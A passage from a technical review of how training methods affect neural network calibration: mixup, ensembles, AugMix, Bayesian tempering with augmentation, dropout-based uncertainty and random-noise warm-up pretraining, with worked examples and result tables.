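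Mixing only close pairs reduces variety, so this version of mixup blends every pair but adapts α to the distance between the two images. With the usual settings, a pair whose squared distance is 10% below average gets an α of about 2.2, which makes even blends likely. A pair 10% above average gets about 0.45, so one image usually dominates. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.47% on CIFAR-10 and 1.11% on CIFAR-100, both lower than with ordinary training followed by temperature scaling.

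*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that images made by blending pixels differ too much from real photographs for the calibration learned on them to carry over. It proposes generating images that mix the content of two classes while keeping the object whole.

None of these comparisons settles whether the networks give their wrong predictions lower confidence than their correct ones. Mixup includes a form of label smoothing, so it might harm selective classification as label smoothing does.

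### Mixup in ensembles

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested mixup with three kinds of ensemble, which average the probabilities of several networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding mixup raised the accuracy of each kind but made its calibration worse. Engineers had expected the two methods to combine well, because ensembling is one of the most reliable ways to improve calibration.

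Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers confidence. If one network gives 0.8 to cat and 0.2 to dog, and another gives the reverse, their average is 0.5 for each. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, but its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. This helps when the members are overconfident. Networks trained with mixup already tend to be underconfident, so averaging them pushes confidence further below accuracy. Wen and colleagues saw the same problem with label smoothing, especially when the smoothing was strong.

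They describe this as a confusion between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Soft labels treat the data as ambiguous, although nearly every image in these benchmarks has one clear label. Soft labels may help a single overconfident network because it has no other source of uncertainty, but an ensemble already gets uncertainty from the disagreement among its members.

Their remedy switches mixup on and off for each class. After every pass through the training data, the program measures accuracy and average confidence for each class on separate validation images. If accuracy exceeds confidence, the network is underconfident on that class, so the program turns mixup off for that class in the next pass. Otherwise it turns mixup on. On CIFAR-10, cars and ships received mixup in less than 10% of the 250 passes, while cats and dogs received it in more than 80%.

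Class-by-class mixup cut the ECE of one type of ensemble to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup. No ensemble lost more than 0.2 points of accuracy relative to ordinary mixup. The effect was smaller on ImageNet, where the ensemble's ECE was 2.0% without mixup, 2.1% with ordinary mixup and 1.5% with the class-by-class version.

The adjustment makes confidence reflect real differences in how hard each class is for the network. But it is coarse, because it treats a clear photograph of a cat the same as a blurred one.

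### When classes overlap

The best theoretical argument for mixup comes from *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023), which proves that temperature scaling can fail badly on data in which the same input can belong to more than one class.

If two of 100 classes overlap in some region, so that an image there is equally likely to belong to either, the right prediction is 0.5 for each, which has an average cross-entropy of 0.69. A network that has memorised a nearby training image of the first class may give that class nearly all the probability and split the rest about evenly among the other 99. Raising the temperature moves probability from the first class to all 99 others, not just the second. The lowest cross-entropy this can reach is 2.99, when the first class has probability 0.5 and the second about 0.005. With more classes,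 the minimum is higher because the second class gets a smaller share.

The theorem says that, even with the best possible temperature, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, as it does for random guessing. It rests on these assumptions:

- a substantial share of the classes each overlap with a few others;
- on every training example, the correct logit exceeds all others by more than the logarithm of the number of classes;
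- the wrong logits on a training example differ from one another by no more than a constant;
- the correct logit changes little in a small neighbourhood around many training examples.

The third assumption matters most because it means that the network has no information about which other class is plausible. Chidambaram and Ge's measurements of the two largest logits in trained networks support the second assumption but do not test the third. Müller and colleagues found that ordinary labels allow the wrong logits to differ. If a network keeps enough of the information in those differences, temperature scaling can do better than the theorem suggests.

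Mixup helps here because blends from both classes fall in the overlapping region and carry both labels, so the network cannot be nearly certain around every training image. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for a modified form of mixup, the error stays below a constant however much the classes overlap. The proof also assumes that classes that do not overlap lie far apart, that the blends cover nearly all of the data's region, and that the overlapping classes contribute to the blends in a balanced way.

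For inputs with d dimensions, the modified form also blends d + 1 inputs at a time. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so each blend would need 3,073 images. Chidambaram and Ge call this unreasonable in practice and conjecture that two images are enough for real networks.

On artificial data with heavily overlapping classes, blends of three or five inputs gave lower cross-entropy than ordinary mixup. On image datasets, blending more than three images made the networks underconfident, so Chidambaram and Ge report only ordinary mixup there. To create overlap between the image classes, they paired each class with another and changed some of its training labels to the partner's. The table compares the ECE of a temperature-scaled network with that of an unscaled network trained with mixup.

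| Data | Changed labels | Ordinary training, temperature scaling | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0% | 0.070 | 0.092 |
| SVHN | 25% | 0.207 | 0.089 |
| SVHN | 50% | 0.480 | 0.131 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 0.489 | 0.063 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 0.585 | 0.065 |

Mixup degraded far less as the overlap grew. Higher accuracy cannot explain the result on SVHN, because the ordinary network was more accurate there.

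But the comparison is unfair to temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100 with no labels changed, the scaled network had a cross-entropy of 5.50. Giving all 100 classes the same probability yields 4.61, and a high enough temperature gets arbitrarily close to that, so the temperature in the experiment was far from the best. Chidambaram and Ge point out that the networks were also trained without the usual measures against overfitting. Guo and colleagues had reached an ECE of 1.3% on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling, compared with 43.7% here. The theorem does not depend on these experiments, but they do not show how large the benefit would be for a normally trained network.

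### AugMix

AugMix combines several distorted copies of one image and keeps the image's label. Wen and colleagues describe the procedure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced:

1. Pick several operations at random, for example a rotation, a sideways shift and a shear, and apply each to the original image.
2. Draw random weights that add up to one, and average the distorted copies with them.
3. Draw another random weight m, and blend the original with this average: x̃ = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug.
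4. Train the network to give the unaltered image its label, and add a penalty if its predictions for that image and for the blended versions disagree.

If the weights in the second step are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and m is 0.6, the final picture is 60% original, 20% rotated copy, 12% shifted copy and 8% sheared copy. All four show the same object, so the label contains only one class.

The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the predictions for the different versions and measures how far each lies from that average. The penalty is zero if the network makes the same confident prediction for every version, so it does not push confidence down the way soft labels do. AugMix is mainly useful for corrupted images, which differ from the training data.

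### Counting augmented copies as evidence

Augmentation that keeps the label raises a different problem for Bayesian neural networks, which is how many observations an image and its augmented copies are worth. A Bayesian network starts from a prior distribution over possible weights and updates it with each labelled example to get a posterior. It then averages the predictions of many sets of weights drawn from that posterior. The posterior narrows as the number of independent examples grows, so the network's confidence depends on how the copies are counted.

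Suppose one labelled image makes one hypothesis four times as likely as another. Counting ten copies of that image as ten independent images would make the hypothesis 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as the other. If the copies are identical, this is wrong, because ten copies contain no more information than one.

*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual training procedure errs in the other direction. At each step, the procedure picks one of K possible versions of an image at random, so on average each version counts as 1/K of an observation and the whole set counts as one. This weighting is right if the versions are identical. If they differ so much that the network's predictions for them are unrelated, each version should count in full, and the 1/K weighting leaves the network underconfident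 about the training labels. Real augmentations fall between these two cases.

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate the right count for a simple problem, estimating an unknown mean. Each measurement has variance σ², and an engineer makes B copies of it by adding noise with variance s². Treating the copies as independent overstates the evidence by a factor of

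T = (s² + Bσ²) / (s² + σ²)

With ten copies and equal variances, T is 5.5, so the ten copies are worth about 1.8 independent ones. As the added noise shrinks to zero, T approaches 10 and the copies together count as one. They never contain more information about the mean than the original measurement. Flipping an image can add information, because it trains the network to treat left and right as irrelevant to the label.

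The count bears on the long-standing puzzle of why Bayesian networks often predict better with a "cold" posterior, which engineers obtain by raising the posterior to the power 1/T with T below 1. This amounts to counting each observation more than once, and it should not help if the model and prior are right. This T rescales the evidence during training, unlike the T that divides a finished network's logits. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that the benefit disappears without augmentation.

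Kapoor and colleagues found that more varied augmentation needed a colder posterior, as their argument predicts. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, simple flips worked best at a temperature of T = 1, random crops at 0.01 to 0.1, and AugMix at 0.0001 or below. These values reflect both the worth of the augmented copies and the quality of the labels, since using a low T also means assuming the labels are reliable, and few in CIFAR-10 are wrong or ambiguous.

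Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, argue that faulty counting is not the whole explanation. A cold posterior still helped in models they built to handle augmentation in a principled way. One averages the network's predictions over all versions of an image before comparing them with the label. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a model can be mathematically valid and still describe the data badly, since nobody labels a photograph by considering all its possible distortions. They derived a likelihood that accounts for the dependence between copies, but it was harder to use and brought no significant benefit over adjusting the temperature T. Such a network's confidence therefore still depends partly on a temperature that the engineer has to choose.

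## Noise inside the network and dropout

Cropping and flipping rely on knowing which changes leave an object recognisable. Engineers can also add random values to the inputs, or disturb the signals and weights inside the network. This noise leaves the labels unchanged, so it can alter confidence only by changing the function the network learns, or by staying on when the network makes predictions.

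### Input noise and smoothness

Suppose a network turns an input x into one number, y(x), and training minimises the squared difference from a target t. Each time an example comes up, the engineer adds a fresh random value ξ to its input, with mean zero and variance η². For small ξ, the output changes by about ξ times the slope y′(x). Averaging the squared error over the noise gives

average of (y(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ (y(x) − t)² + η² y′(x)²

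The expansion also contains a term in the curvature, η²(y(x) − t)y″(x). *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that this term vanishes at the minimum, to the same order of approximation, because the output there equals the average target and the differences y(x) − t average to zero. The noise therefore acts as a penalty on steep slopes. With a variance of 0.01, a slope of 3 adds a penalty of 0.09 and a slope of 1 adds 0.01, so training pushes the network towards smoother functions. The result assumes small noise and a large data set. With several inputs, the squared length of the gradient replaces the squared slope.

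For two-class problems trained with cross-entropy, Bishop's penalty divides the squared slope of the network's output by y(1 − y), where y is the predicted probability. This equals y(1 − y) times the squared slope of the logit. The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 where the network gives a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 where it gives 0.99, so the noise mainly restrains the logit near the boundary between the classes.

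A smooth function's confidence changes gradually around the training data, but it can still become very high far away from them. For example, if the logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of distance from the class boundary, confidence is 0.62 one unit away and 0.993 ten units away, even if all the training data lie within two units of the boundary. Bishop's penalty weights each region by its density of training data, so regions without data contribute nothing to it.

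The later paper *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* trains a network to give similar probabilities to an image and to copies with added Gaussian noise. The effect is again local. The paper's analysis shows that this training flattens the loss in a small neighbourhood of each image, which helps with noisy photographs but does not cover unfamiliar kinds of input.

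### Dropout in training and at prediction time

Dropout keeps each unit with probability q at every training step, so the network cannot depend on any one combination of units. Weight noise can remove connections, as DropConnect does, or add random Gaussian values to the weights.

Engineers usually switch the noise off after training and multiply the weights by q, so that signals keep the same average size as during training. The network then gives one answer per input. Ferianc and colleagues study dropout and weight noise used this way. In Monte Carlo dropout, the noise stays on. The engineer runs the same input through the network many times with different random masks, takes the average output as the prediction and treats the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

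Running the network several times with dropout gives a spread of predictions as well as an average confidence. Four passes that give a class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average as four that all give 0.75, but only the first set shows disagreement. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses 200 passes and reports no significant difference with 50 or 500. More passes measure the spread more precisely, but its size depends on the dropout masks and the network's weights.

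### The Bayesian argument for dropout

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave this practice a theoretical basis. Their argument has four steps:

1. A network with a Gaussian prior over its weights approximates a deep Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The exact posterior is too complicated to compute.
2. A simpler distribution can stand in for the posterior. It consists of one fixed matrix of weights per layer, with randomly chosen columns set to zero. Zeroing a column removes a unit, so drawing from this distribution is the same as applying a dropout mask.
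3. The best fixed matrices are those that bring the simpler distribution closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Up to approximations, this means minimising the prediction error under random masks plus a penalty on large weights. Ordinary dropout training with weight decay already does that.
4. Averaging over masks can then replace averaging over the posterior. The variance of the outputs, plus a constant for measurement noise, is the uncertainty of the prediction.

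If this holds, any network trained with dropout can supply Bayesian uncertainty without further training. Gal and Ghahramani tried it on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, training on the earlier ones and predicting later ones. Far beyond the training data, the ordinary network gave an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on during prediction, the value was still implausible, but the spread was wide. The spread also depended on the network's activation function, and with a different one they had to draw eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

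The third step is the weak point, because minimising a divergence finds the closest distribution of the permitted shape, which may still be far from the posterior. The KL divergence is also infinite here, because dropout gives positive probability to weights of exactly zero, while a continuous Gaussian prior gives every single value zero probability. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, propose a modified divergence to fix this. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) argues that dropout changes the Bayesian model. On test problems with exact solutions, dropout's approximate posterior gave the true model zero probability.

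### Why more data need not reduce the spread

Epistemic uncertainty should usually shrink as independent observations accumulate. Osband objected in 2016 that the spread from dropout at a fixed rate need not do so. A single linear unit is enough to see why. Its prediction is

(z/q) · w · x

where z is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Dividing by q keeps the average prediction at wx. The variance of z is q(1 − q), so the variance of the prediction is

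w²x² · q(1 − q)/q² = w²x²(1 − q)/q

The number of observations does not appear in this formula. The data can affect the spread only through the weight w.

Suppose x = 1, and the unit learns a quantity from measurements that average 10, each with a random error of standard deviation 1. At q = 0.8, training on the squared error gives w = 8, because the dropout variance penalises large weights. The predictions then have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. Both figures are the same after ten measurements as after a million, although the standard error of a simple average falls from 0.32 to 0.001.

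Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, work out the case of d such units, where the spread is the mean prediction times √((1 − q)/(dq)). With 100 units, the example gives a mean of 9.98 and a standard deviation of 0.50. The spread therefore shrinks as the network gets wider, even if the data stay the same. The measurements affect the spread only through their average, so 9, 10 and 11 give the same spread as 0, 10 and 20.

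They also prove that, for networks of any design, duplicating the whole data set leaves the best weights and the spread unchanged if the penalty on the weights stays fixed, because the average loss is the same. Gal and Ghahramani's theory instead weakens the penalty as data accumulate. In the linear case, this only lets the weights grow, which increases the spread. A deep network may learn weights that make its output less sensitive to the masks, but nothing in the method ensures that the spread shrinks at the right rate.

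This matters when a program uses the spread to decide what to try next. In Thompson sampling, the program draws one random prediction for each option and chooses the highest. For example, two options might succeed 60% and 50% of the time, with one dropout unit estimating each. At q = 0.8, the better option's unit is off in a fifth of the rounds. Counting ties as half, the program picks the worse option in 18% of rounds, however long it runs. Osband and colleagues prove that, at any fixed dropout rate, the expected loss in such a problem grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With a reasonable posterior, it grows only about as fast as the logarithm of that number. In their experiments on tasks that require systematic exploration, neither dropout nor NoisyNet, a method with learned weight noise, scaled to the larger problems, even after tuning.

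### Learned dropout rates

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed dropout rate is a "degeneracy" and thank Osband for the discussions behind their work. They learn the rate during training instead. One term in the Bayesian objective pulls the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in larger networks. The prediction error pulls it down, more strongly as data accumulate. A mask of zeros and ones doesn't change smoothly with the rate, so they replace it with values that mostly lie near 0 or 1 but do change smoothly, which lets ordinary gradient methods adjust the rate.

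They tested this on noisy points along a straight line. As the number of points rose from 10 to 10,000, the spread fell, and the estimate of the measurement noise approached its true value. The learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. In the "Deep Insights" chapter of his 2016 thesis, Gal had proved for linear regression that the best dropout rate falls to zero with unlimited data, and so does the spread.

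Learned rates therefore answer the objection in the limit, but Osband and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees how fast the spread converges or how far it is from the exact answer. Gal's chapter also reports that, under one assumption about the measurement noise, a dropout rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective than no dropout, although the network then predicted new data worse. Under two other assumptions, the objective and the predictions agreed.

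Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, replace the usual KL objective with a different measure of closeness and report better uncertainty estimates.

### Gaps in the data

A learned dropout rate is a single number for each layer. It can change with the total amount of data, but it is the same for every input, so any difference in uncertainty between inputs must come from the activations.

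In a network with one hidden layer and dropout on its hidden units, the variance is a sum of terms like the one for a single unit:

((1 − q)/q) Σⱼ vⱼ² hⱼ(x)²

Here hⱼ(x) is the activation of unit j and vⱼ is its output weight. The ReLU, a common unit, outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly. Its square is flat and then curves upwards, so the variance, which is a weighted sum of such squares, also bends only upwards. Along any straight line, the variance between two points therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points. Such a network cannot be most uncertain in the middle of a gap between two groups of training data, whatever its dropout rate.

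This formula need not hold for deeper networks, but a recent experiment found much the same behaviour in them. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted models to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, leaving out all inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. They compared a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 units, at a fixed rate of 0.15, with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network fitted by sampling. Both Bayesian methods gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout network's spread stayed nearly constant. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network's errors were large inside the hole, but its spread was no larger there.

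Repeating the experiment from other random starting weights changed the predictions but not this pattern. But when Djupskås and colleagues pooled the predictions of several networks, the spread widened in the gap, because differently initialised networks disagree most where no data constrain them. Without dropout, the shape of the spread was even closer to that of the Bayesian methods, so the useful signal came from the starting weights, not the dropout masks. These were small networks on artificial curves, and the researchers call for more experiments before anyone rejects the dropout method altogether.

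### Comparisons with weight noise and ensembles

A deep ensemble requires training several networks separately and pooling their predictions. In 2022 Valdenegro-Toro and Mori compared ensembles with dropout and two kinds of weight noise, DropConnect and Flipout. According to the survey in *VOLTA* (2026), ensembles were best at separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *CLEAR* (2025) qualifies this result, reporting that the ensembles' epistemic uncertainty was higher in the right places but far too small overall. It could rank cases well and still need rescaling before use as an error bar.

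*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes dropout as also prone to underestimating epistemic uncertainty and sensitive to the dropout rate and the network design. Yet dropout sometimes does better than an ensemble. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), networks learned to predict the results of simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. An ensemble of ten predicted more accurately, but its intervals were too narrow and covered less than half as many results as they should have. Dropout with learned rates covered all the test results and took a tenth of the computation to train. Full coverage can mean that the intervals are wider than necessary, however. The beam designs also varied in only two respects, which may have left the ensemble's members too similar.

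*The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compares ten dropout passes with an ensemble of four networks on heart recordings with four kinds of added noise. The ensemble had the lower average ECE for one model (0.314 against 0.328), and dropout had the lower average for the other (0.210 against 0.222). Both orderings held for every kind and strength of noise. But the differences were small compared with the remaining errors, and neither method made the confidences reliable.

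### Stochastic masking

Random masks can also improve calibration when they act only during training. In *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first train an image network in the usual way. They then replace its final classifier with a new two-layer one and train only that for 40 more passes through the data. Random masks switch off some of the new classifier's connections, which stay unchanged while they are off. After each pass, the program adjusts the share of connections it keeps, based on the gap between average confidence and a scaled-down training accuracy.

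For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 17.85% to 1.44%, against 4.40% with label smoothing and 5.40% with mixup. Ni and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. These are their results for one network on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.03% | 16.04% |
| + retraining the classifier with random masks | 77.80% | 13.11% |
| + no updates to masked connections | 76.15% | 2.94% |
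| + two-layer classifier | 77.95% | 2.22% |
| + adjustable masking rate | 77.24% | 1.81% |
| + smaller adjustments over time | 77.88% | 1.73% |

Retraining with random masks alone accounts for only about 3 of the 14 percentage points. Most of the improvement came with the restriction on updates. All the results come from a single random seed.

The rule that adjusts the masking uses only averages, so it carries no information about which images the network gets wrong. Ni and colleagues measured how well the network distinguished familiar images from those of other data sets. The AUROC rose only slightly, from 88.07% to 88.91% for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and from 78.66% to 79.05% for CIFAR-100. They did not measure how well confidence separated correct predictions from errors. Their main comparison also omits temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues had found about as effective for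 a ResNet of the same depth.

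## Warm-up training on random noise

The methods described so far add noise during or after training on real data. Cheon and Paik, two neuroscientists at the South Korean university KAIST, instead train the network on images of random noise with meaningless labels before training it on real images in the ordinary way. They introduced the method in a preprint, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024), and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in April 2026. The idea comes from brain development. Neurons fire spontaneously before birth, and this activity shapes their connections before they receive sensory input.

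### How the warm-up works

At every step, the program generates new images the size of CIFAR-10 images, drawing every value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It gives each image one of ten labels at random and trains the network as if the labels were real.

Since every label is equally likely for every input, the expected cross-entropy is

−(1/K) Σₖ log qₖ

where qₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. This is lowest when every qₖ equals 1/K. With ten classes the minimum is log 10, or about 2.30. A network that gives 0.55 to one class and 0.05 to each of the others has an expected loss of 2.76, so training pushes it towards equal probabilities. Accuracy stays at 10% throughout, because there is nothing to learn about the labels.

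Averaged over the random labels, the derivative for the logit zₖ is qₖ − 1/K, the same as for label smoothing with α = 1, where every target is uniform. The program has to keep drawing new noise images and labels, because a large network could memorise a fixed set and become confident.

### Confidence before any learning

An untrained network can give some classes much higher probabilities than others. Engineers usually draw the starting weights with a spread that keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer, and this makes the logits differ. Suppose ten logits are spread like a typical sample from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, from −1.54 to 1.54. The softmax then gives the top class a probability of 0.32, about three times the chance level.

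Cheon and Paik showed this with a small network that has two inputs, ten hidden units and two classes. Before warm-up, its confidence was high in some regions of the input space and low in others, with no data to justify the difference. After warm-up, its confidence was close to 0.5 everywhere.

Untrained networks also tend to favour the same class for most images. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) traces this to the network's design. ReLU units never output negative values, so each unit's average output over all images is positive. Each output node multiplies these averages by its own random weights, which gives every class an offset that is the same for all images. If the mean gap between two classes' logits is twice the gap's standard deviation across images, the network puts 98% of images in the same class.

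In a wide ReLU network with random inputs and no normalisation, the offset accounts for about 32% of a logit's variance after one hidden layer and 74% after five. This agrees with Francazi and colleagues' finding that depth amplifies the bias but doesn't create it. Tanh units, whose outputs average zero, cause no such offset. In one test, untrained two-layer networks sorting pictures of cats and dogs usually put about half the pictures in each class when they used tanh units and average pooling, but nearly all of them in one class when they used ReLU units and max pooling. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) links the bias to the type and position of normalisation layers as well.

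A network can favour one class without being confident, since it could choose the same class for every image with a probability of only 0.11. But Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) found in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* that an untrained ResNet-50 gave a single CIFAR-10 class an average probability close to 1.

That imbalance disappeared during the first pass through the training data, as the average probability of the correct class moved to about 0.1 for all ten classes and then rose for all of them together. Cross-entropy corrects confident errors strongly because its derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is q − 1, where q is that class's probability, and this is close to −1 when q is near zero. Pellegrino and colleagues also tried a loss that ignores images whose correct class has a probability below 0.1. With that loss,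 the class the network had favoured at random stayed dominant throughout training.

These averages do not show that the network's confidence was right after the first pass. A network that gave a probability of 0.9 to a randomly chosen class for each image would also give the correct class 0.1 on average.

### Calibration after training on real images

In their main experiments, Cheon and Paik trained fully connected networks with two to six layers and 256 units in each hidden layer. The training sets ranged from 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 images, and each condition had ten networks. Warm-up lowered the ECE at every depth and every amount of data. It helped most in deep networks trained on few images, where overconfidence was worst.

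In the main example, which used six-layer networks trained on 4,000 images, the average confidence of networks trained without warm-up was clearly above their accuracy. With warm-up, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero (P = 0.43), though a sample of ten networks was too small to rule out a small difference. The ECE also fell, so the improvement was not just overconfidence and underconfidence cancelling out. The result was similar when backpropagation was replaced with feedback alignment, a training method that sends error signals back through fixed random connections and is closer to what a brain could do.

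The networks with warm-up were also more accurate on new images, and higher accuracy alone narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident network. Cheon and Paik therefore compared networks with and without warm-up at equal accuracy, and again after equal numbers of passes through the data, when both had fully converged. The networks with warm-up had lower ECE in both comparisons.

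Both comparisons favour warm-up, but neither shows how much of the benefit comes from the starting confidence itself. The networks with warm-up learned faster, so at equal accuracy they may have had less training on real images, and networks are often better calibrated early in training. At equal numbers of passes, the networks with warm-up were more accurate.

Cheon and Paik also plotted confidence against accuracy throughout training. The two stayed close with warm-up and far apart without it. But they measured both on the training images, where confidence and accuracy also match, at 100%, in a network that has memorised every image.

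The experiments with different amounts of data are better evidence about whether the uncertainty is honest. Networks that see fewer images learn less, and as the data shrank, confidence matched accuracy better with warm-up than without it. Average confidence therefore depended more closely on how much the network had learned. One could test whether this also holds for individual images by removing most of the cats from the training data and checking whether confidence falls on cats in particular.

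### A neutral starting point

The test with unfamiliar images comes closest to that experiment. Cheon and Paik trained the networks on CIFAR-10, then tested them on SVHN house numbers, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Warm-up lowered average confidence on the house numbers, bringing it nearer to chance. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers also rose significantly. Warm-up therefore did more than lower every confidence by the same rule, which would have left the AUROC unchanged.

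A simple example shows how this could happen even though the noise contains no information about house numbers. A trained network's logits are its starting logits plus the change due to training. That change is large on familiar images but may be small on images unlike any in the training data. In this example, training adds 5 to the correct logit of a familiar image and nothing to the logits of an unfamiliar one.

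| Starting logits | Confidence, familiar image | Confidence, unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Spread from −1.54 to 1.54 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| All zero, as after an ideal warm-up | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The first row assumes that the correct class started near the middle of the spread. Starting from zero removes the arbitrary confidence on the unfamiliar image and hardly affects the familiar one. Any confidence the network ends up with then comes from training on data, which makes its uncertainty more honest by the definition used for the four tests.

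But the warm-up does not teach the network which inputs are unfamiliar. The right response to every warm-up input is the same, so the network has no known cases to contrast with unknown ones. Cheon and Paik found that during warm-up, confidence also fell to chance on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, which the network had not yet seen. Its ECE on those images improved, but only because, like Model A, it gave 10% confidence to everything and was right 10% of the time.

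Real networks differ from the simple model because training on some images also changes the outputs for others. House numbers share edges and colours with photographs of cars and ships, so a network trained on those photographs may respond to house numbers with high confidence. A neutral starting point cannot prevent this. It may also weaken ensembles, because members that all start from the same neutral output may disagree less on unfamiliar inputs.

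### Simpler alternatives

If the benefit comes from the starting point, multiplying the output layer's starting weights by 0.01 achieves it with less computation. In the example above, this lowers the untrained network's confidence from 0.32 to 0.102. The method is common enough to appear in introductory teaching. Two sets of notes on a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, *Andrej Karpathy-BatchNorm* and *the weights in a study on fixing the saturated function*, apply it to a small language model. Each of the 27 possible characters then starts with a probability of about 1/27, so the loss starts near log 27, or 3.30, instead of much higher. Francazi and colleagues found that adding an offset to the ReLU or changing how the data are standardised can also reduce the initial bias.

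Warm-up might still do more than scaling down the output layer, since it changes the weights in every layer. Testing this would require training three groups of networks: one with ordinary starting weights, one with a scaled-down output layer and one with warm-up. If the last two groups were equally well calibrated, the noise would be unnecessary. Cheon and Paik's preprint compares only the first and third groups.

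It doesn't include temperature scaling either. Cheon and Paik describe earlier corrections as computationally demanding, but temperature scaling takes little computation. It does need labelled data, whereas warm-up needs no real data. With only 500 images, setting aside 100 to fit the temperature removes a fifth of the training set. A fair test would apply temperature scaling to both groups of networks. When Wang and colleagues did this for mixup, its advantage mostly disappeared. The better separation of house numbers might remain in such a test, because temperature scaling usually changes the order of cases very little.

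It is also unclear how long the effect lasts in larger networks. Cheon and Paik still saw it after their networks had converged, but their training settings may have helped preserve the starting weights. They used the Adam optimiser, which moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001. A typical starting weight in their output layer has a size of about 0.09, so moving it by that amount would take about 900 to 9,000 steps in the same direction. With 4,000 images and, say, 32 images per step, one pass through the data is only 125 steps.

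In Pellegrino and colleagues' ResNet-50, the initial imbalance disappeared within one pass through the training data, or about 1,560 steps. Francazi and colleagues found that training removes initial bias but takes longer when the bias is stronger. Later in training, cross-entropy pushes confidence up again, whatever the starting point.

### Claims about larger models

Cheon and Paik call random initialisation the underlying cause of miscalibration, but their experiments support only the weaker claim that it is one cause in small networks with little data. Their own networks all started from random weights, yet miscalibration varied with depth and the amount of data. Guo and colleagues also linked miscalibration to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. The newer image models that Hekler and colleagues tested had also started from random weights, but they were underconfident.

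Cheon and Paik acknowledge that their tasks were simple, their networks small and their method untested in real applications, but they are confident that the results will carry over to large language models because these also output probability distributions. That is a weak reason. A language model that starts with small output weights already gives all words similar probabilities, so warm-up would have little initial overconfidence to remove. Language models also train for far longer than the networks in the study.

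KAIST's press release *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* claims more than the evidence supports. It links overconfidence at initialisation to hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements by generative AI, and presents the method as applicable to "nearly all deep learning models". The preprint's discussion contains similar claims, but none of its experiments involved a language model or any other generative AI. KAIST also suggests that AI could learn to distinguish what it knows from what it does not. The house-number test offers some support for this, but the experiments did not measure whether the network assigns lower confidence to the CIFAR-10 images it misclassifies.

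### GUIDE

GUIDE uses noise to teach that distinction directly. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, leave an already trained classifier unchanged and train a second, smaller model on its internal activations. The second model sees real images with increasing amounts of noise, and its targets become less certain as the noise grows. An earlier version of the paper, *Guided Uncertainty Learning Using a Post-Hoc Evidential Meta-Model* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025), gives the procedure:

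1. Trace the classifier's output backwards to find which layers and pixels contribute most to it. The second model reads only the most important layers.
2. Make several copies of each image and turn a growing share s of the pixels black or white, starting with the pixels that matter most.
3. For each copy, note the probability c that the original classifier gives to the correct class, and calculate s̃ = s(1 − c²/2).
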